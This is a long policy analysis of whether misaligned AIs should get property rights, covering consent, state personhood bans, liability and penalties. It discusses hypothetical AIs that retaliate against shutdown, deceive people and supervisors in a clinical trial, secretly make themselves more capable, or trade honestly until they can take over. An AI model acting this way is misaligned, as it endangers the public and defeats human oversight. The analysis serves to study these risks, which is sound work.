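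Many people now alive would bear the risk of this growth and die before they benefited from it. Future people would gain the most if no takeover happened first. At the growth rates in the first case, an extra 2% chance of takeover each year would cancel the benefit of faster growth, because 1.05 × 0.98 is slightly less than 1.03. Salib and Goldstein do not deduct anything for this risk because they believe rights would make a takeover less likely.

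#### Would ordinary workers share in the growth?

Most people might not earn more in a richer economy, but Salib and Goldstein argue that even people who did not work for AIs could benefit, because AI inventions would make the work humans do for each other more productive. They compare this with poor countries that grew quickly once they began to trade with richer ones.

Another reason for hope is the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards work that machines have not made cheaper. Suppose people spend 80 on manufactured goods and 20 on care by human workers. If AIs cut the price of goods by 90% and people buy the same amounts as before, they will spend 8 on goods and 20 on care, so care rises from 20% of spending to about 71%. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein mentioned this effect as one relevant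 factor.

But the effect fails if customers are happy to replace human carers with robots. Even if they are not, people who lost factory jobs might seek care work and push carers' wages down. Salib accepted in the AXRP interview that a huge oversupply of labour could drive pay almost to zero.

Salib and Goldstein would address inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether AIs or humans owned them. Their comparison with slavery suggests that such taxes could be hard to achieve under any arrangement. They argue that unfree labour lasted so long partly because its profits went to a small group with strong reason to defend it, while its costs were spread thinly over everyone else. Developers who own their AIs are such a group, and developers with a share of their AIs' revenue could become one.

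### Shutting an AI down also puts other people at risk

The strongest reply to the distributive objection is that developers already risk other people's lives when they shut down or retrain a misaligned AI. The developer gets a more useful replacement, while the AI could retaliate against anyone who might take the developer's side.

In the AXRP interview, Salib said that current law effectively lets the interests of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, determine what all humans do about an OpenAI model. Containing an AI that resisted could also harm everyone. Salib and Goldstein cite Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who argues that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the global internet.

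Using the earlier figures, suppose replacing a misaligned AI is worth 10 to its developer, and that if the AI retaliates, the developer loses 100 and everyone else loses 100,000. The developer will again accept any chance of retaliation below 10%. If nobody else gains from the replacement, the risk is worth taking for society as a whole only when that chance is below about 0.01%.

Salib and Goldstein write as if the company received all of the benefit from a shutdown, but other people may gain more than the company does, because a misaligned AI that keeps running may take over later. If leaving the AI alone carries a 2% chance of takeover and shutting it down carries a 0.5% chance, the shutdown saves everyone else an expected 1,500 and the company only 1.5. If the AI was earning the company 10 a year and no replacement was ready, the company might well leave it running.

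Developers may therefore shut down AIs that would have been safer to leave alone, and keep dangerous ones because they are profitable. The reply is persuasive only for AIs strong enough that they could realistically retaliate.

### Comparing the two options

Most of the distributive objection applies to any policy under which companies build dangerous AIs, although it is often framed as a complaint about AI wealth. With or without AI rights, a developer decides whether to train the system and collects at least some of the income, while people who had no part in the decision share the danger. Whether those people could be said to have agreed to the danger is a separate question that arises either way.

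The division of the gains also matters much less than the size of the risk. Suppose that refusing AIs rights carries a 2% chance of takeover. If granting them rights lowers that chance to 1.9% or raises it to 2.1%, the expected loss falls or rises by about 100, almost three times the entire gain of 35 in the example. Someone who never buys anything from an AI should therefore prefer whichever policy carries less risk, even if developers and AIs keep all the money.

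This makes the objection a weaker argument against AI property than it first appears. If Salib and Goldstein are right that giving AIs rights lowers the total risk, then refusing those rights puts outsiders in extra danger, and developers who refuse so they can keep their AIs' earnings profit from the refusal. If Salib and Goldstein are wrong, the objection is as serious as its supporters believe, because no likely gain to customers could compensate everyone else for the risk.

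The objection is stronger as a reason to doubt the judgement of those who stand to gain. A developer's willingness to run an AI, pay it or shut it down is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable, since the developer in the example would accept risks hundreds of times too high. An AI cannot speak for the public either, because it might gain from the outcome that everyone else fears. The risk estimates used to make the choice should therefore come from people who do not profit from either answer, but the companies that sell AI systems currently hold much of the relevant information.

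## Did the people at risk consent, and could a legislature consent for them?

Most people have never agreed to the risk of an AI takeover, whether or not AIs own wealth. Developers do not ask the public before they train a misaligned AI, pay it or shut it down. But people often put each other at risk without asking, and much of this is acceptable. Philosophers have tried to explain why, though they have mostly written about smaller risks, such as those from driving and vaccines.

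### Why not require everyone's consent?

The simplest rule, allowing a dangerous act only if everyone it endangers agrees, would stop people from driving to work, because every trip carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian who never agreed to it. It would also stop anyone in a block of flats from lighting a gas stove.

If everyone whom an AI decision put at risk had to consent, one refusal anywhere would block it. If only one person in a million objected, a world of 8 billion people would produce 8,000 vetoes. Those people could veto a law that gave AIs property, but also a developer's plan to shut down a misaligned AI that might retaliate, or to leave it running. The only course the rule clearly permits is never to build such an AI, which Salib and Goldstein think might be wise but doubt is feasible. Once the AI exists, the rule forbids every option, so it cannot help anyone choose.

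Developers could try to buy people's agreement. If each person would accept a 0.1% chance of death for $10,000, paying 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion, which no company has. Poor people would probably accept much less than rich people, although their lives are worth just as much, so a developer could save money by asking the poor first.

People also don't consent to the risk by using AI products. A customer who pays for a chatbot agrees to a price and terms of service, and people who never use AI would lose just as much in a takeover.

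### Nozick, Thomson and Hansson on imposing risk

Robert Nozick believed in strong individual rights, so he had to explain how people could be free to endanger each other. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks whether society should forbid risky acts or allow them as long as the person responsible compensates the victims. Allowing them has two drawbacks. First, people would live in fear, and those who escaped harm would get no compensation for that fear. Second, if victims are compensated only for their losses, the person who took the risk keeps the whole gain, whereas they would have shared it if they had agreed on a price in advance. But forbidding every risky act would leave people with very little freedom, and Nozick finds no obvious probability at which a risk starts to violate someone's rights.

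His reasons for prohibition apply strongly to a takeover. Everyone could fear it, and afterwards nobody would be in a position to pay compensation.

Nozick also argues that people who forbid a risky activity to protect themselves must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. In his example, the public stops a man with epilepsy from driving, although he might never have had an accident, and so owes him help with other transport. It is unclear whether a public that refused property to AIs would owe them anything, since Nozick was writing about people. Compensating an AI would also mean giving it wealth, which the ban was meant to prevent.

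Judith Jarvis Thomson asked what is wrong with imposing a risk when no harm follows. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, the gun does not fire, and the neighbour never finds out. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson doubts that people have a right not to be put at risk in addition to their right not to be harmed. If she is correct, a developer that runs a dangerous AI might violate nobody's rights unless the AI attacks. But by then the public could no longer enforce its rights, so it has to decide beforehand which risks to allow.

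In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving may pass this test, because most people endangered by traffic also travel by road or buy goods delivered by road.

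Letting AIs accumulate wealth would be harder to justify under Hansson's test, because a few companies create the danger, everyone else bears it, and most people have no similar risk to impose in return. But present law does no better on the test, since the developer keeps everything its AI earns while the public bears the risk of retaliation.

The two parts of the test can also conflict. Suppose that giving AIs rights lowered the chance of takeover from 2% to 1%, while developers and AIs kept all the money. Everyone would be safer than under present law, but the system would still be unfair. Sharing the money more widely would make it fairer. If rights raised the chance to 3% instead, no realistic share of the money would make up for the added danger.

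### What would people agree to?

Some theories replace actual consent with what people would agree to if they understood the risks. Hypothetical consent is easier to obtain, but people may differ in what they would agree to. Suppose trade with AIs raises a dying patient's chance of a cure by 10 percentage points and everyone's chance of dying in a takeover by 1 point. The patient would probably accept, and a healthy 20-year-old with little to gain would refuse.

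Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, deals with such conflicts by comparing individual objections. It holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Under this theory, small benefits to many people cannot be added together to outweigh one person's grave loss.

This makes risky policies hard to judge. Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children two weeks of painful illness but kill one of them, and no one can tell which in advance. Beforehand, each child trades a nearly certain illness for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is a good bargain. Afterwards, one child has lost her life, and no other child has gained anything comparable.

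In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view, on which we judge such policies by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the right policy on this view satisfies the strongest individual claim, and that each claim depends on how much the person can expect to gain or lose. Rüger argues that the view has consequences few contractualists would accept, and that they should take the ex post view instead, judging policies by what actually happens to people.

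Both views have serious problems, as James shows in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If actual victims can object, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because nearly all of it harms somebody. If only prospects count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

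#### Applying the dispute to a takeover

In a takeover, unlike with the vaccine, everyone would be a victim, so no survivors would have gained at the victims' expense. This removes much of the disagreement between the two views.

On the ex post view, it is hard to choose between granting and refusing rights, because either policy could lead to a takeover in which the same people lose everything. The strongest possible objection to each policy is therefore the same. To choose between them, a contractualist has to consider how likely each is to lead to a takeover, as ex ante contractualists do from the start.

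The ex ante view does give an answer, but the answer depends on the risk estimates and people's ages. Suppose refusing rights brings an immediate 6% chance of takeover, while granting them brings a 24% chance in 20 years. For simplicity, assume a takeover kills everyone. A child with 80 years left expects to lose 4.8 years if the law refuses rights (6% of 80) and 14.4 years if it grants them (24% of 60). The child therefore has a claim of 9.6 years against granting rights. An 80-year-old with 10 years left expects to lose 0.6 years if the law refuses rights and nothing if it grants them.

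The child's claim is stronger, so the law should refuse to grant the rights. On the ex ante view, this is true however many old people there are. Someone who added up the expected losses would instead favour granting the rights if there were more than 16 such old people for each child.

If refusing rights carries an immediate 30% chance of takeover, the child expects to lose 24 years under refusal and still 14.4 under a grant, and so has a claim of 9.6 years in favour of granting rights. Contractualism therefore offers a way to determine whose interests should decide the matter, but no way to estimate how likely a takeover is under each policy.

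Future people are harder to include. Many of them would exist under one policy but not the other, so they could not complain that the chosen policy had made them worse off.

In the vaccine case, the dead child's parents could at least receive some payment. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices are owed compensation. This objection would not matter after a takeover, because nobody could pay the victims, but it would matter after a failed attack that killed thousands of people and left the courts working.

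### Does consent favour one of the options?

Critics of AI wealth object that the public never agreed to the risk. Defenders of AI rights can reply that the public never agreed to the baseline, where AIs can't own property, either. This reply succeeds against anyone who cites the lack of consent as a reason to refuse AIs property, because the lack of consent would also count against refusing.

Refusing AIs rights also depends on action by governments and developers and carries its own risks, so granting rights is not the only choice that might need special permission. Courts and police protect the developer's ownership of the AI, and shutting down a system that might resist is risky. There is also no long period of living safely with moderate-power AIs for a cautious public to try to preserve.

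A surgeon with an unconscious patient is in a similar position. The patient has not agreed to an operation or to going without one, so the surgeon should do what is probably best for the patient. But if the patient will soon wake and the decision can wait, the surgeon should ask. Most of the people at risk from AI can be asked now. So the lack of consent favours neither option, but it counts against letting developers alone choose between them.

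A fair choice would need more than two options. If the public could vote only on whether dangerous AIs should own property, it would have had no say in whether companies should build them.

### What legislatures have decided so far

Some American states have begun to make this choice, and so far they have rejected legal personhood for AI, which is the ability to hold rights and duties under the law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 that would ban AI personhood, declare that AI is not conscious, or do both. Four of the states had enacted bans by September 2026, and several newer bills also expressly bar AIs from owning property.

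The table gives some of the main examples, together with a Delaware proposal that goes the other way.

| State | What the law or bill provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI, animals, the environment or objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | No legal personhood for AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | No legal personhood for AI and other nonhuman entities | Law since 2024, challenged in court |
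| Tennessee | The word "person" in state law does not include AI | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate in 2026 |
| Missouri | AI cannot own property, be a spouse or manage a company | Senate committee hearing in March 2026, not enacted by September |
| Ohio | AI is not conscious and cannot hold various rights | Pending in June 2026, not enacted by September |
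| Delaware | Companies run by AI can own property in their own name | Draft bill awaiting the January 2027 session |

Idaho's law has two sentences, the second of which protects corporations and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022 (Idaho Pressbooks, *Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes Idaho's and Utah's laws as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature as well as AI.

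For now, these bans change little, because AIs have no legal rights anywhere in the United States. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They leave open whether an AI may run a corporation that owns property.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for damage they caused. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea, and later EU proposals dropped it, as *Tool or Colleague?* recounts.

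#### Do these votes amount to consent?

The votes have been lopsided. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2 for Tennessee's law. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Oklahoma Senate did not pass it, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that many other bills also stalled there that year.

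However, the legislators were mostly not voting on takeover risk. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* finds that their main motives were religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm. It also finds that many of the bills share almost identical wording, that they met virtually no organised opposition, and that experts had little input. Accountability also concerned a Kentucky lawmaker, who in September 2026 wanted to make sure that people could not escape criminal responsibility by using AI (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

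If a legislature has not considered whether refusing AIs rights could lead to conflict, it has not accepted that risk on anyone's behalf. The votes show that legislators dislike the idea of AI persons, but not what they would decide if they believed a ban made a takeover more likely.

Researchers could survey the public more directly, but the answers would depend a lot on the wording. People asked "Should an AI be able to own property?" may judge whether AIs deserve it. A better question for this purpose is whether they would let AIs own property if this changed the chance of a takeover from 3% to 2%, or from 2% to 3%. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. That result doesn't measure views on property, and the researchers are not a sample of the people at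 risk. Even a well-designed survey would not establish consent, because a majority of respondents cannot give away everyone else's claims.

### A private deal compared with a statute

No public body has to approve a deal between a developer and its own AI, and the developer can keep the terms private.

The lack of consent is less troubling when the deal makes other people safer. A landlord does not need the tenants' permission to have a gas leak repaired. Similarly, a small payment that persuades a weak AI to reveal its misalignment might not need a public vote. But tenants can call an inspector, whereas outsiders usually cannot check what a developer has promised an AI or what the AI might do with the payment. The case for outside approval grows with the size of the payment, the strength of the AI and how useful the payment would be in a later conflict.

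A statute has several advantages over a deal. Legislators debate it in public, opponents can give evidence, the same rules bind every developer, and voters can remove the people who passed it. Many people accept laws they voted against because of these features.

Legislative consent is weaker when a law risks an AI takeover. A voter who loses one election can usually hope to win a later one and repeal the law, but a takeover would end that possibility for everyone, including the majority that voted for the law. A legislature could respond by requiring a supermajority or a referendum before granting rights to dangerous AIs. But this requirement would protect the present ban, which would be a mistake if refusing rights turned out to be more dangerous.

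Delaware's proposal combines public and private choice. It would create a type of company that an AI agent manages without directors, executives or employees, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). A human or another company would provide the capital and hold an interest similar to a shareholder's. The legislature would set the rules for a 30-month trial, and a committee of state officials would decide which companies could join. Each company would have to tell its business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. That disclosure would protect the partners, but the proposal does not require anyone else's consent to the risk.

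The AI would control the company's property without owning the company, so this arrangement is not a full rights regime. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) still treats it as granting an AI the rights of a corporation in practice.

### One country's choice exposes everyone else

No national legislature can consent for foreigners. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so an American law that raised the risk of takeover would endanger more than twenty times as many people outside the country as inside it. Delaware's legislature represents about one in 8,000 of the world's people.

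A country that keeps the gains from AI also has a reason to accept too much risk. In the earlier example, a developer's AI produced a total gain of 35, and a catastrophe would have caused a worldwide loss of 100,100. If one country received the entire gain but its people bore only 4% of the loss, about 4,004, its legislature could rationally accept a risk of up to 0.87%, while the limit for the world as a whole was 0.035%. Even if every citizen of that country agreed to the law, people elsewhere would still bear the other 96% of the loss.

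Refusing AIs rights has the same problem. If Salib and Goldstein are right, a country that lets developers own and shut down dangerous AIs also exposes foreigners to a conflict they had no say in.

A ban in one place offers little protection from decisions made elsewhere. Companies formed in one American state can generally do business in others, and Fasken notes that 68% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) were incorporated in Delaware in 2022. If Delaware allowed companies run by AI, other states would soon have to decide whether to let them do business there. Idaho's ban protects kinds of company that existed in 2022, but its text does not settle how the state should treat a new kind from Delaware. No state could keep out an AI takeover that began elsewhere.

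A treaty could give more of the people at risk some representation. Countries might agree on a common limit for AI wealth, or promise to consult each other before granting rights to moderate-power systems. A treaty would still leave out future people, and it would poorly represent people who cannot choose their government.

### Should rights come early?

Salib and Goldstein say that lawmakers should grant rights before the first moderate-power AI arrives, and perhaps much earlier. They regard waiting too long as the worse mistake, for three reasons:

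- Nobody may be able to tell exactly when moderate-power AI is about to arrive, and changing the law takes time.
- People could probably still control low-power AIs that had rights, so an early grant would add little danger.
- An early grant would be a believable sign to AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

In their view, it makes sense to grant AIs the rights only once the AIs can reliably use them for their own benefit. They compare today's systems with children, who can cancel their contracts in most American states because they might agree to foolish bargains. One online customer reportedly talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

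The need for consent also favours deciding early. Once AIs can threaten humans, a legislature that grants them rights may be acting out of fear, and consent given under threat is worth little. But a legislature that decides early will know less about how AIs with property behave. AI Frontiers suggests trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale and adjusting or abandoning them as evidence comes in. Such trials would give the public better information, although a misaligned AI might behave well during a trial to obtain wider rights.

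### Could humans take the rights back?

Salib and Goldstein consider the possibility that granting AIs rights early would create a point of no return. Once AIs were part of everyday life as employers, borrowers and customers, people might find it very hard to agree to take those rights away.

They reply that a failed takeover, or something equally frightening, would first unite people against AI rights. They point out that after terrible human crimes, the usual worry is that the public will disregard the rights of the accused too readily. They also think overriding AI rights would matter less morally, because the purpose of those rights was to keep humans safe.

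This reply is most convincing for a sudden, visible attack. AIs that grew rich slowly and lawfully might never cause such alarm, and many people would come to depend on them for wages, loans or tax revenue. American courts also protect corporations against the seizure of their property without compensation. If courts treated AIs the same way, a legislature could end AIs' right to make new contracts but might have to pay for any property it took, which would leave the AIs with much of their wealth.

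Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI are a slippery slope towards disempowering humans. They would require human control over AI systems instead. The history of corporations partly supports their argument. American corporations could own property and make contracts long before 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government could not limit their independent political spending. Salib and Goldstein propose to bar AIs from buying political influence, but a court might strike down such a rule. However, corporations still cannot vote, so one right does not always lead to the next.

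Humans might keep some control even if AIs gained much stronger rights than Salib and Goldstein propose. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that American law could require dangerous AIs to have an off-switch even if it recognised them as persons with a right to continued existence. The switch would suspend the AI and store its state and weights, so humans could restart it later. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. But the argument is about what the law would permit, and a wealthy AI might still be able to stop the switch from working, for example by paying somebody to run a copy abroad.

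#### Rights that are easy to withdraw

The easier it is for humans to withdraw an AI's rights, the less the AI can rely on those rights. In Salib and Goldstein's game, if continued trade is worth 10,000 to an AI, it should trade as long as it sees more than a one-in-six chance that humans will too. Suppose it also sees a 40% chance that humans will later withdraw its rights and leave it with nothing. Trade is then worth 6,000 on average, and the AI should trade only if it sees more than a one-in-two chance that humans will too.

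Salib and Goldstein expect property and contract rights to last longer than a bare right not to be deleted, because humans also profit from trade with AIs. But this cannot fully reassure both AIs and the public. If the public can easily withdraw the rights, AIs have reason to fear that it will. If it can't, the public may no longer be able to take back its original consent.

One compromise would be a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Regulatory Review points out that none of the state bans has one, and suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have been set to expire after ten years. Delaware's proposal would expire 36 months after enactment unless extended. Regular renewal would let new voters reconsider a decision that earlier voters had made for them.

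An expiry date on AI rights, though, could weaken the reason for peace, because an AI whose rights were about to end would have little future trade to lose by attacking. An AI that expected to lose its rights on a known date might attack shortly before it, and humans who expected this might attack first. Legislators could reduce the danger by deciding years ahead whether to renew the rights and by promising that AIs could keep what they had already earned, but that promise would leave AIs with the wealth that had worried the public.

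## Could liability, insurance or taxes return the cost to those who gain?

Lawmakers who cannot get everyone's consent to a danger can still try to make the people who profit from it pay for it, usually through liability. If a developer has to pay for all the harm its AI does to others, it has a reason to treat that harm as its own cost. Suppose a project brings the developer 10 and carries a 1% chance of doing 2,000 worth of harm to others. The developer would go ahead if it weren't liable, but liability adds an expected cost of 20, so it drops the project or looks for a safer way to do it.

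Under a negligence rule, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability only requires proof that the developer caused the harm. American courts mostly use negligence, but they apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way.

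### Harms too large to pay for

Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most 1% of its $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A project earning $20 billion would look profitable to the developer, although the expected harm would be fifty times that amount.

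A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such parties take on too many risky activities and are too careless in them. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on its safety.

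In Shavell's model, a party takes care that costs it *x*, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level of care for everyone together minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A party that cares only about average outcomes and has assets *y* smaller than *L* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

The table applies this to the trillion-dollar developer, with invented figures for how much safety its spending buys. For simplicity, the spending does not reduce the assets the developer could lose. Each total is the safety spending plus either the expected payment or the expected harm.

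| Spending on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $10 billion | $1,000 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | $7 billion | $502 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | $12 billion | $210 billion |
| $50 billion | 0.05% | $50.5 billion | $100 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.04% | $100.4 billion | $140 billion |

The developer does best by spending $2 billion, but society as a whole would do best if the developer spent $50 billion. Under strict liability, it would spend that much only if it owned more than about $27 trillion.

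Negligence works slightly better here. If a court treated spending $50 billion as reasonable care, a developer that spent that much would owe nothing after a catastrophe. It would therefore be willing to spend the money if it owned more than $20 trillion, but no developer owns that much. Shavell finds that, in general, a party that can escape liability completely by being careful has a stronger incentive to be careful than one that can only make an accident less likely.

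Negligence liability also depends on which decisions courts examine. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

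If the catastrophe is a takeover, the developer's expected payment falls from $10 billion to zero, because no court would be left to order it. No insurer would pay claims, and no treasury would distribute tax revenue. Liability, insurance and taxes can therefore protect people from a takeover only by changing what developers and AIs do beforehand.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, because afterward there may be no court to collect the money. When an AI causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, its developer would compensate the victims for their losses and also pay punitive damages, an additional sum for the catastrophe it had risked.

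Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have done $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

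He combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a talk he gave that February, lists the same three elements.

The award has to depend on how often a dangerous system leads to a lawsuit of this kind. If every system with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe led to one, an award of $2 billion would make the developer account for the full risk in advance. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion.

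For larger risks, the developer may be unable to pay even for the near miss. Suppose the trillion-dollar developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a near miss as well as its 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The court would have to award $10 trillion after a near miss to make the developer account for the whole expected harm of $1 trillion. But it could collect at most $1 trillion, so the developer's expected payment is $100 billion. That is ten times what the developer would expect to pay for the catastrophe itself, even if courts survived, but only a tenth of the expected harm.

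If the purpose were compensation, the money would also go to the wrong people. In the clinical trial case, a hundred participants share $2 billion for a risk that fell on everybody. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that sum would give each person 25 cents. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes putting part of the damages into a fund for AI safety, which would at least do something for people who weren't plaintiffs.

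### Objections to near-miss damages

American law does not currently allow such awards. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve sums many times the victim's loss. The award in the example is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so. Legislation could also establish developers' liability before the first case arises, which is important because developers respond to the liability they expect, and a series of lawsuits might change the rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

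Weil was answering an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. They worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can reward benefits to outsiders directly through grants, prizes or tax credits. He adds that regulators can require known safety practices but are badly placed to make companies search for new ones, which companies have a reason to do if they expect to pay for whatever goes wrong.

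Kevin Frazier, who works on AI and law at the University of Texas, objects that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. Weil answers that liability needs no prior agreement about how dangerous AI is, because courts respond to harm that has already happened. This is a good answer for ordinary damages, but not for the punitive part of his proposal, which depends on a disputed estimate of the risk. If one expert told the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% and another said 0.002%, their figures would imply awards of $2 billion and $20 million. Weil accepts that the estimate is hard to make, but points out that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before they have seen how a system fails.

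Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A company could, for example, cheaply stop its AI from committing small, visible frauds without changing the goals behind them. Its legal bills would fall, but the danger would remain. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil agrees that this is a problem. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

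Weil also makes a larger concession, that his framework works poorly if developers expect near misses to be rare, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be. But in debates about AI wealth, people most fear an AI that trades honestly for years and attacks when it can win. Such an AI has good reason to avoid small failures that would reveal its intentions, so its developer might never face a near-miss lawsuit. Weil's framework is much better suited to careless or impatient AIs.

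Some risks would escape liability altogether. If a company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it, and competitive pressure leads another company to release something dangerous too early, no court will hold the first company responsible. Developers can move abroad, and a government that takes over its country's AI projects might bar lawsuits against them. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is practical.

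Liability applies with or without AI rights. A developer that provoked retaliation by shutting down a misaligned AI could have to pay for the damage, and so could one that left the AI running because it was profitable. Liability might discourage deals in which an AI reveals its misalignment, since the confession could later help victims prove that the developer knew of the danger. A legislature could protect developers that promptly reported such confessions, but it would have to avoid excusing those that reported them and then changed nothing.

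### What changes if the AI has money of its own?

An AI that owns property can pay for the harm it does. Salib and Goldstein count this as an advantage of giving AIs rights, mainly because it offers a way to influence them. Threats have little effect on an AI that already expects to be deleted. Once an AI has an income, courts can fit the penalty to the offence, for example by fining it or barring it from some kinds of business, as they can bar a dishonest lawyer from practising.

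An AI's wealth could also be used to compensate victims. If an AI with $5 billion caused $2 billion of damage, it could pay for all of it, even if its developer had gone bankrupt years before. But if the developer is worth $1 trillion and already has to pay, the AI's $5 billion adds almost nothing to what victims can recover.

#### How large should penalties be?

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties, such as limits on self-improvement, to AI rights, and they argue that ordinary damages are the wrong penalty for breaching those duties. An AI that secretly makes itself more capable may harm nobody at the time, so damages based on actual harm could be zero. They would base the penalty on how much the breach helped the AI become a high-power system that humans could no longer govern.

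Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at $100 trillion, and training a forbidden successor raises its chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Training the successor is then worth $10 billion to the AI. If regulators catch one such breach in four, the penalty must exceed $40 billion to deter the AI.

An AI that owns $20 billion cannot pay this. It expects to lose at most $5 billion, a quarter of its wealth, so it breaks the rule. It is judgment-proof for the same reason as the developer. A ban on future trade would add to the penalty. If that trade were worth another $30 billion to the AI, its expected loss would rise to $12.5 billion and it would obey.

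A rich AI is easier to control than a poor one in that it has more to forfeit. But it can also do more with a successful breach, and may value the breach more highly. Forfeiture also requires an authority strong enough to take the money. An AI can ignore fines if it expects to defeat the courts, or move its money to an accomplice beforehand if it expects to be caught.

Salib and Goldstein warn that excessive penalties could make it impossible for AIs to trade productively with humans. They think AIs could bear severe penalties more easily than people could, because very competent actors find it easier to comply. Their reasoning depends on regulators rarely making mistakes. If regulators wrongly convicted 0.5% of law-abiding AIs each year and fined each of them $40 billion, a law-abiding AI rich enough to pay would lose $200 million a year on average to false convictions. An AI that earned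 less than that from trade would do better to stop trading.

### Could developers hide behind their AIs?

Someone who profits from an AI might also use its legal status to avoid paying for harm it causes. This was one of the main objections to the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that some robots might become "electronic persons". Critics predicted that a company would give an AI risky work and little money, then tell victims to sue the AI when something went wrong.

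Suppose an AI earns $1 billion a year, pays its developer a fifth, and spends nearly everything else on its own goals. After five years the developer has received $1 billion and the AI has $50 million left. The AI then causes $2 billion of harm. If only the AI is liable, its victims recover 2.5% of their losses, and the developer keeps the $1 billion it received.

States have also avoided liability for the debts of an organisation they created. Several governments used the International Tin Council to try to control the tin market, and it ran up large debts that it could not pay when the price collapsed in the 1980s. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because the council was a separate legal person and the courts found no rule that made its members responsible for its debts.

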